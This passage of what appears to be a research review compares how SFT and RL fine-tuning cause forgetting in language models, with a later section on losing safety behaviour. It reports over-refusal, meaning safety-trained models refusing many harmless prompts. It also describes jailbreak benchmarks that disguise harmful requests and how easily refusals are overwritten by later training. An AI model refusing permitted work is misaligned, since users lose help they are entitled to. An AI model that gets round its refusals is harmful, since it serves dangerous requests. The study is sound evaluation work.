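| Training method | Benchmark | With reasoning | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
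| SFT | MMLU-Pro | −16.9 | −9.9 |
| SFT | POPE | −5.2 | −0.7 |
| GRPO | MMLU-Pro | +0.8 | +2.2 |
| GRPO without a drift penalty | POPE | −12.4 | +5.4 |
| ReMax | MMLU-Pro | −12.1 | +1.0 |

ReMax is an RL method that compares a sampled answer with the one the model gives when it always picks the most likely token. It appears to cause almost as much forgetting on MMLU-Pro as SFT with a reasoning prompt, but none with a direct prompt. GRPO without a drift penalty worsened or improved performance on POPE, depending on the prompt.

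SFT lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 16.9 points when the model reasoned first, but by 9.9 points with the direct prompt. Reasoning first raised the starting model's score by 7.5 points and the SFT model's by only 0.5, so SFT seems to have removed most of the benefit of reasoning. A simple change of format is a less likely explanation for the 9.9 points that were lost under both prompts.

A researcher could also retrain the model for a few steps on examples in the old format, using problems unrelated to the test questions. If the score recovered almost at once, the ability had probably survived. The starting model should get the same retraining, in case the examples improve its score as well. The closest existing evidence is the "re-invoke" stage in the SDFT study, which recovered more than half of the average drop. Much of the damage was therefore reversible, but this test depends on how quickly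 the score recovers, which the study was not designed to measure.

Internal representations offer evidence that doesn't depend on the answer format. In the Wikipedia comparison from *RL's Razor*, these representations changed much more under SFT than under RL. But a model can represent text differently and still use it equally well. A more specific test would train a simple classifier to read the right answer from the model's internal activations, before and after fine-tuning. If the classifier still succeeded on questions that the fine-tuned model answered incorrectly, the information would still be in the activations.

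Zhang and colleagues tracked the perplexity of answers that the starting model had written for earlier tasks. Perplexity rose steadily during SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning. During SFT on the GRPO-trained model's reasoning, it fell for the 3B model and stayed low for the 7B model. This measure doesn't depend on a grader, but a change in answer format would also raise it, since the earlier answers use the old format.

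The evidence points to both kinds of loss. The scores below chance are hard to explain without a change of format, while TruthfulQA scores fell even though the test required no writing. No study here measures how much of SFT's drop comes from each kind.

### How far benchmarks move together

The choice of benchmarks would matter less if scores on most of them fell together. Joshi and colleagues calculated the correlation between each pair of abilities across the SFT and SDFT runs on science. Most pairs were strongly correlated, so settings that hurt one ability tended to hurt the others.

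They then checked whether three abilities could replace all nine when choosing settings by joint score. Of the 84 possible sets of three, 23 gave exactly the same runs on science as the full suite, for both SFT and SDFT. From these, they picked MMLU, MATH and WildGuardTest, a safety test, to cover different kinds of ability. This set also gave the same runs as the full suite on tool use and the bar exam. Twelve of the 23 sets did so for both methods on both tasks, and the worst choice from any of the 23 lowered the joint score by less than 1.4 points.

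This is good evidence that a small suite can help a developer avoid bad settings, but weaker evidence about how much a model has forgotten. Correlation measures whether two scores move together, not whether they move by similar amounts. On the bar exam, the three chosen tests identify the right settings but overstate SDFT's advantage. They give a drop of 10.5 points for SFT and 2.9 for SDFT, compared with 9.9 and 5.4 for all nine.

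The correlations may also depend on the range of settings. In a sweep that runs from mild to catastrophic forgetting, abilities will fall together because the most aggressive runs damage nearly all of them. Among milder runs, abilities can move in opposite directions. The SFT run on science with the best joint score had an average drop of only 1.4 points, but instruction following fell by 9.0 points and coding rose by 5.8. With Qwen 2.5 14B, SFT on the bar exam raised coding by 7.0 points and lowered MATH by 19.6.

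Reporting losses separately can reveal declines that gains on other benchmarks hide in an average. If every improvement counts as zero, the drop for the 7B science run rises from 1.4 to 2.2 points. Counting only losses exaggerates forgetting when scores are noisy, because chance gains no longer offset chance losses. A table of individual benchmark scores shows the declines without this exaggeration.

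A correlation among nine tested abilities doesn't guarantee anything about a tenth. None of the nine covers long documents, languages other than English or conversations with several turns. An untested ability might follow the tested ones if the same settings damage it, but training data can also affect something specific. For example, training on thousands of short answers might make a model write worse essays without changing its score on any of these tests, so a developer who cares about essays needs to test them directly.

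### Do familiar tasks hide forgetting under RL?

Forgetting can also look small because the model knew the tasks well before training. This is Luo and colleagues' main objection to the sequential experiments by Lai and colleagues.

Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B in sequence on seven question-answering datasets: ScienceQA, TextVQA, VizWiz, GQA, Geometry3K, PathVQA and Super-CLEVR. These cover subjects such as school science, text in photographs, geometry and pathology images. By the end, SFT had lowered accuracy by an average of 10.4 points from each task's best level, and GRPO by 2.3. Average final accuracy was 54.0% for SFT and 60.0% for GRPO, compared with 62.9% for an SFT model trained on all seven tasks at once.

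The pattern held in shorter sequences with other models, with two task orders, and on text-only maths and medical questions. However, each result comes from a single run, and each method was tested at only one learning rate. The gains were also unequal. On PathVQA, accuracy rose from 21.8% to 62.2% under SFT but only to 41.3% under GRPO, so the gain under SFT was about twice as large.

Luo and colleagues point out that these datasets came out two to seven years before the model, which may have seen them or similar material in pretraining. Fine-tuning might then only need to bring out existing skills, with smaller changes to the model. They built a new benchmark called MRCL (Multimodal Reasoning Continual Learning) using three criteria:

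- The datasets should be recent. All five appeared between May and October 2025.
- The correct answers should be unfamiliar to the model. Luo and colleagues measured the average negative log-probability per token that an untrained Qwen3-VL 4B gave to the reference answers. It was generally higher than on the older tasks.
- The untrained model should score low enough to leave room for learning.

These criteria reduce the risk of earlier exposure but can't rule it out. An answer can also be improbable because of its format. One task requires a route written as comma-separated directions, and a model might assign that format a low probability even if it can read the map. Luo and colleagues adjusted for answer length and tried to limit these formatting effects.

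They trained Qwen3-VL models on the five tasks in order. For the 4B model, accuracy in per cent was:

| Task | SFT, after learning | SFT, at the end | GRPO, after learning | GRPO, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedBookVQA (medical images) | 74.2 | 52.1 | 71.0 | 60.6 |
| Navigation (shortest routes) | 72.8 | 5.7 | 46.1 | 15.3 |
| We-Math2.0 (geometry) | 46.8 | 37.4 | 61.4 | 56.2 |
| Puzzle (jigsaws) | 85.5 | 71.8 | 74.5 | 66.5 |
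| FinMME (financial charts) | 34.6 | 34.6 | 43.7 | 43.7 |
| Average | 62.8 | 40.3 | 59.3 | 48.5 |

GRPO lost 10.9 points on average, far more than the 2.3 in the older sequence. So RL can forget a good deal. But SFT lost 22.5 points, about twice as much, and RL also forgot less than SFT at the other two model sizes. The next table includes GSPO, a variant of GRPO that applies clipping to whole answers instead of single tokens:

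| Model | SFT learned | SFT lost | GRPO learned | GRPO lost | GSPO learned | GSPO lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 57.5 | 22.2 | 55.9 | 11.6 | 64.7 | 14.8 |
| 4B | 62.8 | 22.5 | 59.3 | 10.9 | 70.1 | 14.1 |
| 8B | 62.6 | 20.0 | 66.1 | 9.5 | 69.4 | 13.8 |

"Learned" is the average accuracy on each task right after training on it, and "lost" is how far that average had fallen by the end. GSPO learned more than SFT at every size and still lost less, so SFT's extra forgetting here did not come from learning more.

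Navigation accounts for more than half of the loss under both SFT and GRPO in the 4B model. Without it, the average loss would be 11.3 points for SFT and 5.9 for GRPO. The SFT loss would be close to the 10.4 points in the older sequence, but the GRPO loss would still be more than twice what it was in that sequence.

The navigation benchmark counts a route as correct only if every step is right, so small drops in per-step accuracy cause large drops in the score. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 82% of ten-step routes, and one that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 35%. An 8-point loss per step therefore becomes a 47-point loss on the benchmark. The test also includes routes of 11 to 15 steps, which are longer than any in training.

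### Whether SFT had a fair chance

Luo and colleagues probably set up SFT less carefully than RL in this experiment. They give a learning rate of 0.000005 for the RL methods but none for SFT, and they describe no sweep for either. Their SFT data contained bare answers, whereas the RL models reasoned before answering. In the jigsaw experiments by Zhang and colleagues, bare answers caused by far the most forgetting of the three kinds of SFT data.

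The FinMME results are another sign that the SFT recipe was poor. At all three model sizes, the SFT model scored lower on FinMME right after training on it than the untrained model did with the same kind of prompt. For the 8B model, the score fell from 47.6% to 38.1%. Training on the four earlier tasks may have caused some of this drop, but a good recipe should at least improve the model's score on the task it is being trained on.

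Differences in training settings also complicate the comparison between old and new tasks. Luo and colleagues used an RL learning rate five times that of Lai and colleagues, and their standard GRPO runs had no drift penalty. Either difference could have increased forgetting regardless of the tasks. The choice of model is a less likely cause, since Lai and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL 8B on three of their older tasks and found that GRPO lost only 0.2 points while SFT lost 7.1. Running both task sequences on one model with the same settings would show how much familiarity matters. A hyperparameter sweep for each method would show whether RL keeps its advantage.

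Luo and colleagues also propose an RL method, continual policy optimization, which discourages further changes to the parameters that moved most on earlier tasks. With the 2B model, it lost 11.5 points, about as much as GRPO, though it had learned more. It lost only 2.4 points with the 4B model and 1.8 with the 8B model, so forgetting under RL is at least partly avoidable.

### Original abilities and newly learned tasks

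A model fine-tuned on a sequence of tasks can lose what it learned from earlier tasks, what it could do before any fine-tuning, or both. A single forgetting score can mix these losses together. To separate them, researchers can measure accuracy on a task before any fine-tuning, after the model learns that task, and at the end of the sequence.

| Task and method | Before | After learning | At the end | Lost since learning | Change from the start |
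|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA, SFT | 90.5 | 95.2 | 76.1 | 19.1 | −14.4 |
| ScienceQA, GRPO | 90.5 | 95.6 | 93.0 | 2.6 | +2.5 |
| Navigation, SFT | 3.3 | 72.8 | 5.7 | 67.1 | +2.4 |
| Navigation, GRPO | 20.8 | 46.1 | 15.3 | 30.9 | −5.5 |

The ScienceQA results come from Lai and colleagues, and the Navigation results from the 4B model of Luo and colleagues. On ScienceQA, the model started near the maximum score and had little new skill to gain, so most of what SFT lost was ability the model already had. On Navigation, SFT lost 67 points but ended slightly above its starting score, so nearly all of the loss was newly learned skill. GRPO lost fewer than half as many points but ended below its starting score. The two methods have different starting scores because the reasoning prompt helped the untrained model. SFT's starting score was so low that its final score could hardly have been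 much lower.

Measuring forgetting from a task's best score after training can also miss damage entirely. In the study by Lai and colleagues, the model scored 37.7% on Geometry3K before training and 20.2% after the full SFT sequence. The SFT model trained on all tasks at once scored lower, at 18.1%, so later tasks are unlikely to be the main cause. GRPO ended at 38.4% when the model reasoned before answering, but at 23.8% when it was trained to answer directly. Much of the drop may therefore come from answering without reasoning first, under either method. If accuracy was already low straight after training on geometry, the forgetting score would include little of this loss.

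Benchmarks outside the sequence measure the loss of original abilities more directly. On the external suite used by Luo and colleagues, the average drop was 8.8 to 15.1 points for SFT and 4.0 to 8.6 for GRPO and GSPO, depending on model size. RL again forgot less on average, but not on every test. With the 8B model, GRPO lost 24.9 points on DocVQA (questions about scanned documents) and 24.6 on RealworldQA (questions about everyday scenes), while SFT lost 2.0 and 5.1. A 15.4-point gain on MathVista, a test of maths with images, offset much of GRPO's loss in the average. On a suite of only DocVQA and RealworldQA, the 8B model would have shown about seven times as much forgetting under GRPO as under SFT.

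## Measuring the loss of safety behaviour

A model declines harmful requests because its developers trained it to. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) evaluated models at successive stages of training and found that the pretrained versions almost never refused, while the instruction-tuned ones refused reliably. A pretrained model may already contain the information needed to answer a dangerous question, and later training adds a disposition to refuse. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken refusals without changing scores on a knowledge test.

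Safety scores can fall much more than general knowledge scores. In the bar-exam results from Joshi and colleagues, after SFT on legal questions that did not call for harmful answers, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.2 points lower on MMLU and 12.0 points lower on WildGuardTest, a safety test.

In a more controlled comparison, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained one copy of Mistral 7B to refuse harmful requests using GRPO, and another using a variant of GRPO meant to make refusals survive later training. They then fine-tuned both copies with SFT on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The copies gained 7.1 and 7.5 points on maths and lost 0.8 and 1.0 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the second kept clearly more of its refusals. Two models can therefore have similar task gains and similar losses of general knowledge but differ in how much safety behaviour they lose.

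Refusals may be fragile because they are uniform. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B Instruct 1,000 harmful instructions, and half of its answers began with "I cannot provide information". With ordinary instructions, the most common opening accounted for about 1% of answers. In a separate test, a model learned a fixed refusal as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, in roughly 100 steps. This suggests that refusal training mostly teaches a model to produce a particular string when a prompt looks harmful, and that later training can easily overwrite this response.

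The same study took pretrained models, trained them to respond safely, and then continued SFT on harmless data. When the safety training used varied refusals that explained the harm, the share of harmful answers from Mistral 7B rose from 10.5% to 70.1% during the harmless stage. For eight other kinds of safety training answers, the share ended between 73% and 87%.

RL can also reduce safety. When Sabbaghi and colleagues used GRPO to make their safety-trained models more helpful, safety declined. *Bait* (2026) reports that RL with a harmful reward erodes safety more than SFT on harmful examples does.

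### What WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest measure

WildJailbreak tests whether a model still refuses when a user disguises a harmful request, for instance as part of a story. According to *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), the dataset covers nearly 5,000 such tactics. WildGuardTest contains both plain and disguised requests, some harmful and some harmless.

On both tests, the model writes a free-form answer and a second model, WildGuard, judges it. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes WildGuard as a classifier that recognises refusals by their meaning. A search for phrases such as "I cannot" would miss refusals worded differently, and fine-tuning is quite likely to change how a model words its refusals.

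Joshi and colleagues score these judgments against the datasets' labels, so a model presumably gets credit both for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones. Of WildJailbreak's 2,210 evaluation prompts, 210 are harmless, so under this scoring a model that answered everything would score about 9.5% and one that refused everything about 90.5%. Qwen 2.5 7B starts at 21.5%. If it answers all the harmless prompts, it refuses only about 13% of the harmful ones, and its score can fall by only about 12 points before it complies with every request.

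In an average over nine benchmarks, a 10-point fall on each of the two safety tests adds only 2.2 points to the drop, and gains on other benchmarks can offset even that. When Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 14B on science with SFT, the average drop was 1.3 points, which would satisfy a 2-point forgetting budget. But WildJailbreak fell from 32.8% to 24.9%, while coding rose by 8.2 points. The six-benchmark suite from the SDFT study contains no safety test, so it could not have shown this loss.

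### Safety after SFT and SDFT

The following scores, in per cent, are for the runs that Joshi and colleagues chose by joint score.

| New task | Method | WildJailbreak, 7B | WildGuardTest, 7B | WildJailbreak, 14B | WildGuardTest, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 21.5 | 77.2 | 32.8 | 79.8 |
| Science | SFT | 18.0 | 75.1 | 24.9 | 77.9 |
| | SDFT | 13.4 | 73.0 | 19.0 | 75.5 |
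| Tool use | SFT | 17.6 | 73.8 | 26.6 | 78.2 |
| | SDFT | 15.8 | 74.3 | 23.2 | 77.6 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 10.7 | 65.2 | 15.2 | 73.5 |
| | SDFT | 11.8 | 70.9 | 16.7 | 74.8 |

Every run lowered both safety scores, even though all three tasks are harmless. The better method depended on the task. After science training, SFT scored higher than SDFT on both safety tests at both model sizes. SDFT also gained 2 to 3 points more on science, which may explain part of its larger safety loss. On the bar exam, SDFT gained more than SFT and still scored higher on both safety tests, with the clearest lead on WildGuardTest for the 7B model.

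The 7B runs on tool use had equal task gains, so they give the cleanest comparison. SFT scored 1.8 points higher than SDFT on WildJailbreak, and SDFT scored 0.6 points higher on WildGuardTest. These benchmarks have 1,910 and 1,425 test prompts respectively, so the choice of prompts alone gives each score a standard error of about 1 point, and the two methods are effectively tied. For the 14B model, SFT scored 3.4 points higher on WildJailbreak, with a slightly higher task gain.

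These results count against the idea that on-policy data always protects safety better, though SDFT gives only indirect evidence about RL.

Chen and colleagues compared RL with SFT on both safety tests but published only the average drop over five benchmarks, from which the safety loss can be partly estimated. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU with SFT, the average drop was 38.5 points, or 192.5 in total. The model started at about 44% on IFEval, according to the later reruns, and about 50% on MATH. It must have started below 40% on Countdown, because GRPO raised its score there by 60.4 points. Losing every point on those three tests would account for roughly 135 points, so its scores on the two safety tests must have fallen by at least 50 points or so combined.

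SFT therefore seriously damaged safety in that run, though the run probably used the aggressive settings that caused avoidable forgetting elsewhere. We can infer little about GRPO from the same reasoning, because although its average rose by 0.2 points on this task, better maths could have offset a fall of several points in safety. Joshi and colleagues also give only averages for their gentler reruns, so we don't know whether those runs preserved safety.

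### A bound on safety drift

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, use a theory and experiments to argue that RL with verifiable rewards can preserve safety. In the theory, a model responds to a prompt by picking one of a finite set of paths $r$, such as refusing or working through the request, and then writing its answer along that path. Each path has fixed probabilities $g(r)$ of earning the reward and $s(r)$ of being safe.

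As in the earlier formula for the RL target, a drift penalty of weight $\beta$ leads to an optimum that weights each path by $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$. The change in the safety rate then satisfies

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[s]\big| \le \frac{|\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}(s, w)|}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w]}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi^*$ the optimum. (The proof in fact shows that the two sides are equal.) If a path's chance of earning the reward is independent of its safety, the covariance is zero and the safety rate stays the same. Without independence, the change is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0)}$, where $\chi^2$ is another measure of the distance between two distributions.

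For example, suppose a model refuses a prompt 80% of the time and is rewarded only for complying. With $\beta = 1$, refusals would fall to about 60%, and the worst-case bound would allow a change of 51 percentage points. With $\beta = 0.1$, refusals would almost disappear, and the bound would allow a change of 200 points, which rules out nothing. Cho and colleagues trained with $\beta$ at 0.001 or less, so the worst-case bound is probably of little use for their models. Their argument depends on independence, which they assume rather than measure.

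The theory also treats each prompt separately. A maths training set contains no harmful prompts, so neither the RL objective nor the SFT objective favours changing the model's answers to them. SFT on maths can still weaken refusals because all prompts share the same parameters. A theory that leaves out shared parameters can't explain why one method would disturb refusals more than the other.

### What the experiments compared

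Cho and colleagues compared six RL models and two SFT models with their starting models, all from the Qwen 2.5 family. They used 1,418 harmful prompts from five sets, covering subjects such as hate speech and physical safety. A classifier labelled each answer as harmful or not, and another model scored it from 0 to 4. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points under RL and rose by 24.8 percentage points under SFT.

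The RL average depends heavily on two runs that started from Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, a model with little safety behaviour to lose. It gave harmful answers to 63% of the prompts in BeaverTails, the largest set. Without those two runs, the average change under RL is a rise of about 2.4 points instead of a fall of 3.2.

The closest comparison is between the three 32B models, which all started from Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct and trained on reasoning problems, mostly maths. Weighting each set by its number of prompts gives these changes, in percentage points:

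| Model | Harmful answers | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | +4.0 | +0.6 | +3.4 |
| SFT (OpenThinker) | +15.2 | +11.6 | +46.7 |
| SFT (s1.1) | +34.3 | +10.0 | +40.0 |

MATH500 and AIME 2024 are maths tests, and AIME is much harder. The SFT models became less safe than the RL model, but they also improved far more on these tests. The RL model's improvement on AIME amounts to one question out of 30. Other groups trained and released the SFT models with their own data and settings, so the comparison doesn't match learning rates or compute either. An SFT run that stopped after a gain of 0.6 points on MATH500 might have lost very little safety.

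RL also caused some loss of safety behaviour. On BeaverTails, the RL model's share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, a larger change than the choice of prompts could explain. The 0-to-4 score also rose.

Results from a 7B model are better evidence for RL. Training the pretrained Qwen 2.5 7B with RL raised its MATH500 score by 13.6 points, more than either SFT model gained, while its rate of harmful answers rose by only about 2.6 points. But this model had never learned to refuse reliably, and before RL it gave harmful answers to 26% of the BeaverTails prompts. The result shows that a large gain in maths can come without a large rise in harmful answers, but it is weaker evidence on whether RL preserves refusals that a model has learned.

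### Safety during large-scale training for reasoning

Olmo 3 is a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints from each stage of training, so safety can be measured after each one. The stages are pretraining, SFT, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally RL. One branch produces an ordinary assistant (Instruct), and another produces a model that reasons at length before answering (Think).

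Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7B checkpoints on two sets of harmful requests. The percentages of unsafe final answers were:

| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
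| Think, after RL | 7.6 | 15.3 |

SFT produced most of the safety here, which is the opposite of its role in the forgetting experiments, where it trains an already safe model on something unrelated. DPO raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and RL then lowered it on SORRY-Bench, so the difference between the SFT and RL rows combines the effects of DPO and RL.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, shows the Think model becoming safer on harmful WildJailbreak prompts, with its score rising from 23.4 after SFT to 27.5 after DPO and 39.0 after RL. On AILuminate, however, the same model became slightly less safe between SFT and the end of RL.

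Latif and colleagues also tested five versions that went straight from pretraining to RL. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% after training on instruction following to 55.7% after training on general tasks, compared with 39.0% before RL. After RL on maths, the rate fell slightly on SORRY-Bench, to 35.1%, but rose on AILuminate, to 39.2%. The effect on safety evidently depends heavily on what RL trains on, so a result from maths may not hold for other rewards.

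Comparing large-scale RL with well-tuned SFT at equal task gain, starting from the same safe model, would settle the question. Neither the Olmo checkpoints nor the models in the study by Cho and colleagues provide this comparison.

### What a fair safety comparison needs

Besides equal gains, such an experiment needs a starting model with safety behaviour to lose, because any method can look harmless on a model that already complies with most harmful requests. Results also vary among models that do refuse. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) examined models before and after they learned from a stronger model's reasoning. The success rate of one kind of jailbreak rose from 7.9% to 58.6% for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, whereas Qwen3 8B became harder to attack. A comparison should therefore cover several starting models and report how often each refuses harmful requests before training.

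Refusals of harmless requests need to be reported separately from refusals of harmful ones. A model that refused everything would get a nearly perfect score on harmful prompts, and its combined score could still be high if most of the prompts were harmful. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a 7B reasoning model. Both refused every plainly stated harmful request, but they also refused 36.4% and 41.2% of harmless prompts, up from 1.6%. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that mixing too many safety examples into fine-tuning data to prevent forgetting also made models reject harmless queries. In a large audit of models, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no relationship between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones, so one rate cannot be used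 to estimate the other.

Long reasoning makes safety harder to judge. A model may work out harmful details in its reasoning and then refuse in its final answer, and users of open models can read both. Latif and colleagues therefore had a judge label the reasoning and the answer separately, and also counted a response as unsafe if either part was. A reasoning model can also run out of tokens before it answers. Counting the missing answer as a refusal would improve the model's safety score just because its reasoning ran too long, so they reported the share of responses that contained an answer.

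Both models should also be tested in the same mode, either with reasoning or without it. Qwen3 models can answer in either mode using the same parameters. Turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe final answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points across four model sizes, although the increase was small for the largest. If an RL model reasons and an SFT model answers directly, some of the difference in safety may come from the mode rather than the training. The same judge should also score every model in a comparison, because rates from different judges aren't interchangeable.

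Finally, safety needs a limit of its own when researchers choose which run to report. The budget rule extends easily:

$$\arg\max_\lambda G(\lambda) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\lambda) \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ D_k(\lambda) \le \epsilon_k \ \text{ for each safety measure } k$$

Here $D_k$ is the loss on one safety measure, such as the fall in refusals of harmful requests or the rise in refusals of harmless ones.

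Joshi and colleagues chose their 7B runs by joint score. If no safety test score could fall by more than 5 points, the chosen SFT runs on science and tool use would pass. The chosen SDFT runs on the same tasks had slightly higher joint scores but would fail, because their WildJailbreak scores fell by 8.1 and 5.8 points. Other SDFT runs in the sweep might pass with a somewhat smaller task gain, but finding them would require the safety scores of every run. On the bar exam, both methods' chosen runs would fail.
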